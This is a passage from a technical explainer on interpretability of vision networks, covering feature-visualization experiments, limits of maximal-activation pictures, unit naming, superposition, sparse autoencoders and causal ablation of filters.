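If bigger networks have room to give each feature its own unit, their units might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses in the two-photograph task, covering 767 units.

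None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures for all nine. One network had been trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image that fool a classifier. Its synthetic pictures were considerably more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but still less helpful than its photographs.

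The most worrying result came from a slightly harder version of the task. In the standard version, the test photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very high, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthetic reference images and also dropped sharply with photographs. So even people who seemed to understand a unit mostly understood its most extreme responses.

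Colin and colleagues had participants either click where they expected a unit to respond in a new photograph or describe in words what it responded to, so there was no second option to eliminate. The networks were all vision transformers. One trained on ImageNet labels scored 86 on the clicking task, where chance is 50, and four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. More accurate networks weren't reliably easier or harder to interpret. Networks whose units responded to small, well-defined regions did better, but six networks are weak evidence for a pattern. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the scores don't show how much the picture helped.

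Participants gave their most confident descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest score of the six networks on the clicking task. This result supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning.

Newer methods for making pictures may do better than the 2017 recipe that most of these tests used. Görgün and colleagues compared one of them, VITAL, with older methods in a study of 58 people. Participants rated how well pictures matched a category name or a set of highly activating photographs, and wrote descriptions of category pictures. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The comparison with photographs partly favors VITAL because it is designed to make pictures that resemble highly activating photographs. The descriptions are stronger evidence because participants didn't know the category. But describing a picture correctly doesn't show that someone can predict how the activation will change when part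 of a photograph changes.

### Following a picture through the layers

A different kind of test needs no human participants. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a picture explains how a network handles photographs, the network should process the picture and the photographs in similar ways. They used the category outputs of InceptionV1 because it is clear what each should respond to.

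For the output "cat", for example, the researchers synthesise a picture, run it through the network and record the activations in every layer. They do the same with photographs of cats. For each layer, they compare the two lists of activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. To set a scale, they also compare cat photographs with each other and with photographs of other things, such as aeroplanes. A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph from some other category.

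Averaged over all the categories, the scores were close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose only in the last third.

The low scores in the first few layers are not a serious concern. A picture with strange colours and textures will activate different edge and colour filters from a photograph, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is harmless. Low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because those layers respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with real cats. The rise at the end is only weak evidence that the picture is a good explanation, because optimisation adjusts the picture until the last layer responds strongly, which almost guarantees some agreement near that layer.

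The check covers only category outputs, and a picture of a filter in an early layer passes through fewer layers before reaching that filter. The results also come from a single method of making pictures. VITAL might score higher because it matches the activations of real images in several layers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on any new method, but note that passing it wouldn't prove that a method is trustworthy.

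### Two extremes do not determine a function

Even a perfect optimiser would not fully show what a unit does. A unit is a function that turns an image into a number, and its picture shows only the image that gives the highest number. Some researchers also look for the image that gives the lowest, but two very different functions can share both images.

Suppose that the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and consider

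$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^9$$

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so pictures of the two units' extremes would be identical. But at *x* = 0.8, *f* gives 0.8 and *g* gives about 0.13. Both functions also increase steadily, so knowing that a unit's output never decreases as *x* grows doesn't help to tell them apart.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Φ(*f*) be everything that a perfect pair of pictures provides, which is the two extreme images and the unit's values on them. Let *D* be any rule for turning this into predictions of the unit's activation on other images. One rule is always available. Predict the value halfway between the minimum and maximum, and the error can never exceed half the range. The theorem says that no rule guarantees anything better. For any rule *D* and any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with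 the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \big|\, f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \,\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The powers of *x* show why. For any *x* strictly between 0 and 1, a high enough power of *x* is as close to 0 as you like, and a high enough root is as close to 1 as you like. All these functions have the same extremes, so whatever activation a reader predicts at *x*, the prediction will be wrong for one of them by almost half the range or more.

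The theorem holds for increasing functions and for units in neural networks, including networks trained in the usual way. A second theorem shows that the extremes don't even guarantee a correct judgment of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the cases Geirhos and colleagues consider, guarantees are possible when the function is constant, or when it is a straight line with a single input, since two points determine a line.

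With more than one input, even a plain weighted sum escapes. Compare the vertical-edge filter with this one:

```
-2.8  0  2.8
-0.1  0  0.1
-0.1  0  0.1
```

For pixels between 0 and 1, both filters have a highest sum of 3 and a lowest sum of −3, and the same patches produce those values. If the edge covers only the bottom two rows and the top row is uniform, the original filter gives 2 and the new filter gives 0.2. This difference would show in pictures made with a strong enough penalty on distance from mid-grey, because the new filter's lower rows would come out fainter. But this works here because the unit is a simple sum, and the reader has to know how strong the penalty was.

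These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that pictures usually mislead. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people did better with synthetic pictures than with nothing. A reader who wants to rely on a picture needs some other reason to think that the unit behaves well between its extremes. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a model's owner can alter such pictures without changing the model's ordinary behaviour, so the pictures are a poor tool for outside auditors.

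### What a picture of the maximum leaves out

Someone who uses these pictures could reasonably say that nobody should use them alone. *Feature Visualization* itself ends by saying that the method will never be enough on its own. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with dataset examples. On this view, a picture suggests a hypothesis about the filter, then photographs and the filter's weights show whether it is right.

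That is sensible advice, but following it means giving up much of the causal claim, which was the reason for preferring synthetic pictures to photographs. How well the advice works depends on what is missing from the picture.

One thing the picture leaves out is the filter's threshold. If the vertical-edge filter has a bias of −2.5, its activation is the sum minus 2.5, or zero if that is negative. The best patch and the picture stay the same, but the filter now outputs zero for any edge with less than five sixths of the full contrast. Here the weights and photographs do reveal the threshold, because the bias can be read directly and photographs with weak edges would show that the filter does not respond to them. In a deep layer the bias means little on its own, because the inputs are other filters' activations, so the threshold has to be found mostly from photographs.

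Pictures can explain a filter only if they include more than its strongest examples, especially when its responses are graded. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, silenced each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. These figures may understate the importance of the top photographs, because the total counts helpful and harmful changes alike, so tiny changes on thousands of photographs can add up. Still, the top nine images clearly miss most of what a channel does.

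Pictures of a filter's maximum can also give the wrong idea of what it responds to. One unit in the same network, number 136, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. A picture of its maximum would presumably show snow. Sampling photographs at every level of activation corrects this, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) named such sampling as a big advantage of dataset examples. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* divides the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and takes random photographs from each. Written explanations also seem to benefit from covering all levels of activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a crowdsourced comparison of five methods for explaining units in vision networks. The clear winner was Oikarinen and Weng's, which fits its descriptions to the whole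 range of activations.

Inhibition is harder to see in a picture. A filter whose weights are 0, 0, 1 in every row measures only how bright the right column is. With a weak penalty on distance from black, its picture is identical to the vertical-edge filter's, with two black columns and a white one. The left column is black in the edge filter's picture because brightness there would lower the sum, but in the other picture only because of the penalty. On a white wall, the edge filter gives 0 and the other gives 3.

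Pictures of the minimum help in this case. The image with the lowest sum has a white left column for the edge filter and is entirely black for the brightness filter. Borowski and colleagues found that people did better when they also saw weakly activating images, although Colin and colleagues' control suggests that part of the gain came from the process of elimination. In the first layer, the weights also show this difference. In later layers, a negative weight shows only that some other channel suppresses this one, so a researcher must also explain that channel to learn what kind of image is involved.

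Photographs and weights are less help with how units combine. A picture shows one unit in isolation, but the next layer takes input from hundreds at once. For example, the activation of the unit that responds to cat faces and car bodies may be unambiguous in the next layer if a unit that responds to wheels is also active. *Feature Visualization* suggests optimising an image for two units together and shows that the result can be informative. But the last convolutional stage of InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels, which make more than 520,000 pairs, before counting larger groups. The paper concludes that interpolating between units can show how a few directions interact, but there are hundreds. Dataset photographs also tend to activate related units together, so they don't show what each unit contributes.

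Finally, a picture of a unit doesn't show what the network does with the unit's output. In the small street classifier with filters A and B, A's picture correctly showed a vertical edge, but silencing A didn't change the label. At the end of InceptionV1, the classifying layer reads the channel averages directly, so its weights show part of how the network uses them. Elsewhere, a unit's output passes through many more layers, and a researcher has to intervene on the unit to find out whether it matters.

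There is evidence that a unit can be easy to describe without being important. Leavitt and Morcos discuss class selectivity, how much a unit's activation differs between categories. In one set of experiments, silencing highly selective units did no more damage than silencing units that responded to a confusing mixture. Another group silenced many units at once and found that selectivity was mildly useful. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and these performed about as well as ordinary ones and sometimes better. Pictures of highly selective units might look very clear, but the networks didn't need such units to classify images well.

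### Turning a picture into a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis step by step. They start with the claim that units selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks work, which nobody could refute because "foundation" could mean almost anything. A slightly better version predicts that such units exist, but finding some wouldn't show that they matter. The next version predicts that silencing them will reduce accuracy. In the strongest version, if the network depends on individual units that respond to curves, silencing one should reduce accuracy on images with round objects, with larger drops for more selective units. If the network depends on combinations of units instead, silencing a direction that represents curves across many units should reduce accuracy more.

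The same approach works for a picture. Channel 143 in the layer mixed4a responds to dog fur and also to a spoon, so the claim "it detects fur" is wrong. The claim "it responds to textures like short fur, whether or not the object is an animal" is consistent with the response to the spoon and leads to further predictions. Smoothing the fur in a photograph of a dog while leaving the eyes alone should lower the activation a lot, and covering the eyes should lower it only slightly. A close-up of a fur coat should activate the channel strongly.

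A claim about the channel's role needs a separate test. If the network uses channel 143 to recognise dogs, silencing it should cause more errors on photographs of dogs than of cars. If errors rise equally for both, or not at all, the claim is wrong, even if the description of the texture is right.

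## Choosing the units to explain and naming them

A rule such as "if the wheel filter is active, then car" makes sense only if the filter named "wheel" responds to wheels and little else. Causal claims about a filter depend on its name in the same way. A name can fail to describe a filter well, as with channel 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and car bodies. Its pictures in *Feature Visualization* also include foxes.

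Suppose 60 photographs of cats and 40 of cars activate a channel, and a researcher who has looked at only a few of them names it "cat face". The rule "if cat face, then cat" is wrong for the 40 cars, even if the network labels every car correctly. Silencing the channel might also lower the score for "sports car", and the researcher could conclude that the network uses cat faces to recognise cars.

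Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, rejected the idea that the channel detects something cats and cars have in common, because the pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no shared property. They call such a unit polysemantic. A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right is different, because it responds to one kind of thing that varies in appearance. The boundary is partly a human judgement. Cats and foxes could reasonably count as one thing, but cats and cars could not.

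Polysemantic units make the weights hard to interpret too. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

### More features than units

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in networks small enough to understand completely. One network was trained to compress five made-up features into two units and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

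To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes all the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the readings before the bias are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent.

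Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is absent 90% of the time, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs. If each is absent half the time, that rises to 81%. The pentagon also shows why the units become polysemantic, since a unit along the direction of feature 1 has a positive activation for features 1, 2 and 5.

A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

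Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition in InceptionV1. A channel in mixed4c responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such channel and instead spreads the car feature over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, which suggests that polysemantic units are not simply a failure to tell things apart. This is one example, though, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. But they also say that the ReLU encourages features to line up with single units, because it acts on each unit separately. Many early units in InceptionV1 do respond to one thing.

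### Naming a filter by overlap

Researchers need a way to name thousands of filters without looking at each one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat every filter as if its job were to mark out a concept in an image, and measure how well it does so. They built a collection of images called Broden, in which people had labelled regions with 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and other concepts. The procedure is as follows:

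1. Run every image through the network and find the activation that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the filter's channel to the size of the image and mark every pixel above this threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the pixels that are either marked or labelled. Both counts run over the whole collection, leaving out images that have no labels in the concept's category.
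4. Accept the concept if the result, called the intersection over union, is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Here is a made-up example for the concept "wheel", with only three images:

| Image | Marked pixels | Wheel pixels | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the side | 600 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Bicycle in the shade | 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Person beside a round clock | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
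| Total | 800 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,700 |

The score is 300 / 1,700, or about 0.18. The filter gets the name "wheel", although it missed the bicycle and was active on the clock.

A score of 0.18 is respectable. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show filters from a large ResNet with scores between about 0.09 and 0.29. The cutoff is only 0.04, which requires about 8% overlap if the marked and labelled areas are equally large. For concepts that cover much of the image, however, the cutoff can be too strict. Each filter marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so one that perfectly followed a concept covering 20% of them would score at most about 0.025 and fail. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changes how many filters get names but not how networks rank against each other. The cutoff is therefore good enough for comparing networks, but naming a single filter needs more evidence.

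People agreed with many of the automatic names. Raters looked at 15 image patches for each filter of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, here trained on scenes. Among filters that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the names written by people. The gap is partly because the method can only use names that are in Broden. It called one filter "chequered" that people had called "windows".

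Keeping only the top name also hides polysemantic units. If both "cat" and "car" pass the cutoff and "cat" scores higher, the filter is named only "cat". *Compositional Explanations*, a later extension, allows names such as "cat OR dog". These names are more accurate, but a rule that uses one doesn't show which of the two was in the photograph.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are special. They randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new direction mixed all the old channels. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network is just as accurate, but the number of different concepts that matched a direction fell by 80%. Filters are therefore much better candidates for naming than random directions, although *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions also often look meaningful.

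If polysemantic units come from a shortage of units, a wider layer should separate more concepts. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of one layer to 768 channels, many more concepts appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Perhaps few other concepts were useful for telling scenes apart.

### Names written by language models

Most newer methods don't need labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare a unit's most activating images with a list of words. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to caption the most active parts of images and a language model to summarise the captions. MAIA is a language-model agent that can look up activating images, generate new ones and edit them before describing the unit.

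*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet category names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to sum up the best three concepts in one phrase, and the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's name. One unit started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". For about a quarter of the units, the language model had proposed the final name, and the rest kept a name from ImageNet.

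The usual way to check a name was to show people the unit's top images and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, another version of *Beyond Top Activations*, point out that this lets names that are too broad pass. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 5 on two photographs of dogs and 0 on eight others, three of which show other animals. "Dog" and "animal" both fit the top images perfectly. The correlation between the activation *a* and the presence *c* of the concept, over all *N* images, tells them apart:

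$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here *μ* is an average and *σ* a standard deviation. The correlation is 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Measuring correlation with human raters is expensive because someone has to check every image for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues put the cost at about $600 for one name of one unit. Their raters also made mistakes 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in one image out of a hundred, raters report about fifteen false sightings for every true one. Showing raters mostly the images that affect the result, and weighting their answers by reliability, cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

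Oikarinen and Weng's method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, performed best in this comparison, ahead of newer methods based on language models. This is a reason to doubt one-word names, since the best descriptions could list several things.

LINE came later and wasn't in that comparison. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored it by AUC and correlation, averaged over six networks (two of them transformers) with 100 units each. The AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the concept activates the unit more than a control image does, so random guessing would give 0.5. The correlation is the one described above, with a model called SigLIP in place of the human raters.

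| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, which picks from category names | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The correlation of 0.047 means that the name accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation, even though an AUC of 0.95 suggests that the problem is nearly solved. The two scores can differ this much because a picture of weightlifting may activate the unit more than almost any control image, but most photographs contain no weightlifting, and the unit's activation still varies among them. SigLIP's errors probably lower the correlation as well. The AUC also favours LINE somewhat, because the test and LINE used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above the other methods', and its correlation hardly changed. Describe-and-Dissect had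 a higher correlation than LINE on the two networks trained on scenes, and a bug affected its results on the transformers.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited objects out of photographs. Removing the volcano or the steam train from a picture brought the matching unit's activation close to zero. This is better evidence than a score on generated pictures, although the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artifacts.

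They acknowledge that the loop may explore only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings. A search that starts from "tabby cat" will probably find better words for cats and never try words for cars. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models name units better when they also see contrasting examples, using ResNet channels and directions from sparse autoencoders. Contrasting examples should help narrow names that are too broad, like "animal", but a unit with two meanings still needs two names.

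### Directions instead of filters

If a feature is a direction that involves many filters, one can look for the direction and name that. A sparse autoencoder does this without being told which features to look for. Let *x* be the list of all channel activations at one position in an image. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions *d* and, for each, a function *f* that gives its activation, which is never negative. Training minimises

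$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where *b* is a constant offset. The squared term is the error in rebuilding *x*, and the other term is a penalty on total activation, which *λ* makes stronger or weaker.

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the activation vector has length 1 and points exactly in the direction of feature 1. The autoencoder could rebuild it with feature 1 at strength 1, or with its neighbours, features 2 and 5, at strength 1.62 each. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the total activation is 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the correct answer.

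In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on the network's first five main layers, giving them two to eight times as many directions as the layers had units. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and have small ones.

The most striking results concern curves in the layer mixed3b. Each unit in a well-studied family there responds to curves at a particular angle, but no unit covers some of the angles. The autoencoder found directions that match the known units and others that fill several of the gaps. Gorton checked this with drawn curves at a range of angles and sizes. Someone who had explained the layer filter by filter would have concluded that it could not detect curves at the missing angles.

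The autoencoder also split up confusing units. It separated an early-layer channel that earlier researchers could not categorise into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and some more complex patterns. It separated a channel for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

Another unit responded to curves at two very different angles. It separated into two single-curve directions and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third direction was the autoencoder's mistake, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger *λ*. As *λ* rose, the double-curve direction weakened and the single-curve ones strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the strength of each direction depends on a number the researcher chooses. She calls the work a very early report and offers examples instead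 of a systematic count.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. His version drops the penalty and keeps the 32 largest activations at each position, which reduces the common problem of many directions never becoming active. He found directions for animals facing left or right, parts of animals, colours and kinds of dog. In mixed4d, the 5×5 filters typically accounted for 40% to 60% of a direction for an animal part, and filters of other sizes accounted for the rest. This too is a small study based on examples.

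### One curve feature or many

Gorton's curve directions still come as a set, with each direction covering a range of angles. The number of directions depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. Suppose a layer stores a curve's angle as a point on a circle and the autoencoder uses one direction at a time. The worst squared error is about 15% of the point's squared length with eight evenly spaced directions, and below 1% with 36. Training a bigger autoencoder therefore favours finding more "curve detectors", even though the network itself is unchanged.

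Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, remove this incentive by grouping directions into blocks. In the formula below, *D* holds the directions of block *g* and *z* the list of coordinates that say where in the block the activation lies:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \big(\text{number of blocks with } z_g \neq 0\big)$$

The penalty counts active blocks, so moving around inside an active block does not increase it. Finding the exact minimum is generally too hard, and the three versions that Fel and colleagues train approximate it in different ways. A reader can see from the result how strongly a feature is present and which variety of it is present.

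When the method was applied to InceptionV1's curves, a single block stayed active as a drawn curve turned through all 360 degrees, whereas the units and the autoencoder directions had each covered only a narrow range of angles. The block has 16 directions available. As the curve turns once, 59% of the variation in the block's output goes round a loop once, 18% goes round twice and 12% goes round three times. The part that goes round twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some units respond to both. It might also explain units like the double-curve one, which Gorton interpreted as two features sharing a unit.

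Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve directions come from the autoencoder, not the network. This conclusion has some independent support. On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered 53%. However, this data fits the assumptions that the blocks are built on. On DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16, which suggests that they don't just use every dimension available.

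The conclusion is stronger for the autoencoder's directions than for the units. A researcher chooses how many directions an autoencoder has, but the units are part of the network. Each unit has its own ReLU and connects to later channels through its own weights, so a single continuous feature may summarize what the layer represents well without matching how the next layer uses it. Olah and colleagues traced how individual curve units are built from earlier weights and feed into detectors of circles and spirals.

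### What a symbol can stand for

Methods that turn filters into rules mostly assume one concept per filter, and each result above causes a different problem for them. For a polysemantic filter, "channel 55 is active" is still either true or false, and a rule built on it may predict the network's output well, but translating it as "cat" is inaccurate. A direction from a sparse autoencoder may have a clearer name, but the rule then describes the autoencoder's approximate copy of the layer, and the researcher has to check how much the copy leaves out. A block holds an angle, which doesn't fit a true-or-false statement well. A rule would need a condition like "there is a curve between 20 and 40 degrees", and someone has to choose those limits.

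Deep channels may not be local to one part of the image either. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) rebuilt photographs from single channels in the last stage of four convolutional networks, by passing each channel's activation backwards through the network with small learned corrections of scale. Each channel's reconstruction showed the whole scene, including the background. In ResNet-50, on photographs of pets, one shared pattern made up about 96% of the reconstructions' energy on average. A classifier adds some channels and subtracts others, and most of the background cancels in the sum, leaving mainly the animal. By this account, small differences between largely similar channels identify the animal.

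The corrections were trained to make the channels add up to the original photograph, which probably encourages each channel to look like the whole scene. In one of Shu's controls, a penalty on spread-out images made the channels more local without making the reconstruction much less accurate. So the amount of background in each image partly reflects the method. The differences between channels still affected the network's predictions. Shu ranked channels by how much of their energy fell on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, then removed 70% of them and ran the network on other Birmans. Its probability for "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last and 0.83 when the order was random.

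Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs one direction for detecting it and another for changing it. Suppose a layer has two units, and a boat adds (1, 0) to the activations while the brightness of the sky adds some multiple of (1, 1). A researcher can measure the boat without the sky by subtracting the second activation from the first, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations amounts to adding two boats and removing one unit of sky brightness. A researcher who intervened along the detecting direction would therefore change both, and might credit the boat with an effect of the sky.

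The directions thus depend on the method, including its penalty, the number of directions and whether they come in blocks. Some findings are the same across methods. Units, autoencoder directions and blocks all show that mixed3b represents the angle of curves, though this counts as one feature or dozens depending on the method. Anyone who uses a named direction in a rule should therefore report the method and its settings along with the name, and check whether the rule still holds when they change.

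## Intervening on filters to find what they cause

A filter can have an accurate name and still make no difference to the network's output. An intervention can test whether a filter affects the output, but the same filter can look essential or useless depending on several choices the researcher makes.

### The network as a causal model

In the definition that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give in *The Hydra Effect*, a structural causal model has four parts:

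$$M = \langle U, V, F, P(u) \rangle$$

*U* holds the background variables, whose values come from outside the model. *V* holds the internal variables, and *F* contains a function for each one that computes its value from its direct causes. *P*(*u*) gives the probability of each setting of the background variables. Once those are set, the functions determine the values of the internal variables.

A convolutional network already has this form. The photograph is the background, the activations and scores are the internal variables, and the functions are the weighted sums and ReLUs that the program computes.

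The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, is a notation for interventions. Writing *do*(*A* = 0) means replacing the equation for *A* with the constant 0 and leaving every other equation alone. Whatever the network computes from *A* can change, and nothing upstream of *A* does. If *Z* is the unit, *z′* the replacement value and *Y* the output, the effect on photograph *u* is

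$$\text{effect} = Y(u) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z'))$$

McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's whole causal model down to each weight, can set any variable exactly and can read all of them at once. But the model has an enormous number of variables, and hardly any of them comes with a meaning.

### Observing, intervening and looking back

Pearl separates questions about what goes with what, questions about what would happen if someone changed something, and questions about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, an argument for basing explanations of AI on causal models, calls them observational, interventional and counterfactual. The small classifier that outputs "street" when 0.1 × A + 2 × B is above 4 shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose it sorts 100 photographs:

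| Photographs | A | B | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 ordinary streets | 3 | 3 | 6.3 | street |
| 1 foggy street | 3 | 1.9 | 4.1 | street |
| 50 beaches | 0 | 0 | 0 | not street |

In the observed data, the label is "street" in all 50 photographs where A is active, so the rule "if A is active, then street" has no exceptions. An intervention sets A to the same value in every photograph. With A set to 3, the beaches would score 0.3 and keep their label, so 50 of the 100 photographs would be labelled "street". With A set to 0, 49 would be. A is therefore perfectly associated with the label but has almost no effect on it.

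The counterfactual question is about a single photograph. An ordinary street would still have been classified as "street" without A, but the foggy street would have scored 3.8 and lost that label. A therefore made the difference for that photograph, although it hardly matters on average.

To answer a counterfactual question in most fields, researchers must first infer the background conditions from what happened. For an ordinary image classifier this step is trivial, because the input image is the only background condition and the researcher already has it.

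### Running an ablation

A researcher has four things to choose:

1. The unit, which can be a filter, a group of filters or a direction.
2. The replacement value.
3. The photographs to run, such as one image, one category or a whole test set.
4. The output to measure.

The replacement value can change a filter's measured effect a lot. Suppose a filter has an activation of 5 on one photograph and an average of 4 over many photographs, and it adds to the score with a weight of 0.5. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 2.5, which is the effect of having no filter at all. Setting it to its average lowers the score by only 0.5, which is the effect of what is special about this photograph. A filter that always outputs 4 would have an effect of 2 under zeroing and none under averaging, which is reasonable because it carries no information about the image.

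A third option, called activation patching, is to copy the activation from a run on another input. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. The researchers take a recording that the network correctly recognises as rain, replace one component's activation with the activation from a run on a different sound, and check whether the output moves towards that sound. Patching is a narrower test than zeroing because the result depends on which input supplied the replacement.

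Testing filters one by one gets expensive. Silencing each of VGG16's 4,224 filters in turn on 50,000 photographs takes about 211 million runs. Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with an estimate from the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z - z')\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial Z}$$

Here *z* is the filter's activation. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every filter. The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the filters, as in the example above. It can be badly wrong when a large change switches later ReLUs on or off.

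The choice of output also matters because some measures miss effects that others detect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses several, including the correct category's score, its margin over the highest-scoring other category, its probability and the share of predicted labels that change. Suppose a network with two categories gives the correct one a score of 10 and the other a score of 5, and an ablation lowers the correct category's score to 8. The margin falls from 5 to 3, and the probability from 99.3% to 95.3%. The predicted label stays the same, so a researcher who counts only changed labels would conclude that the unit does nothing.

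### Silencing one filter at a time

In 2018 researchers disagreed about whether single filters matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared each channel's class selectivity with the damage from silencing it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the rank correlation was −0.43, so silencing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

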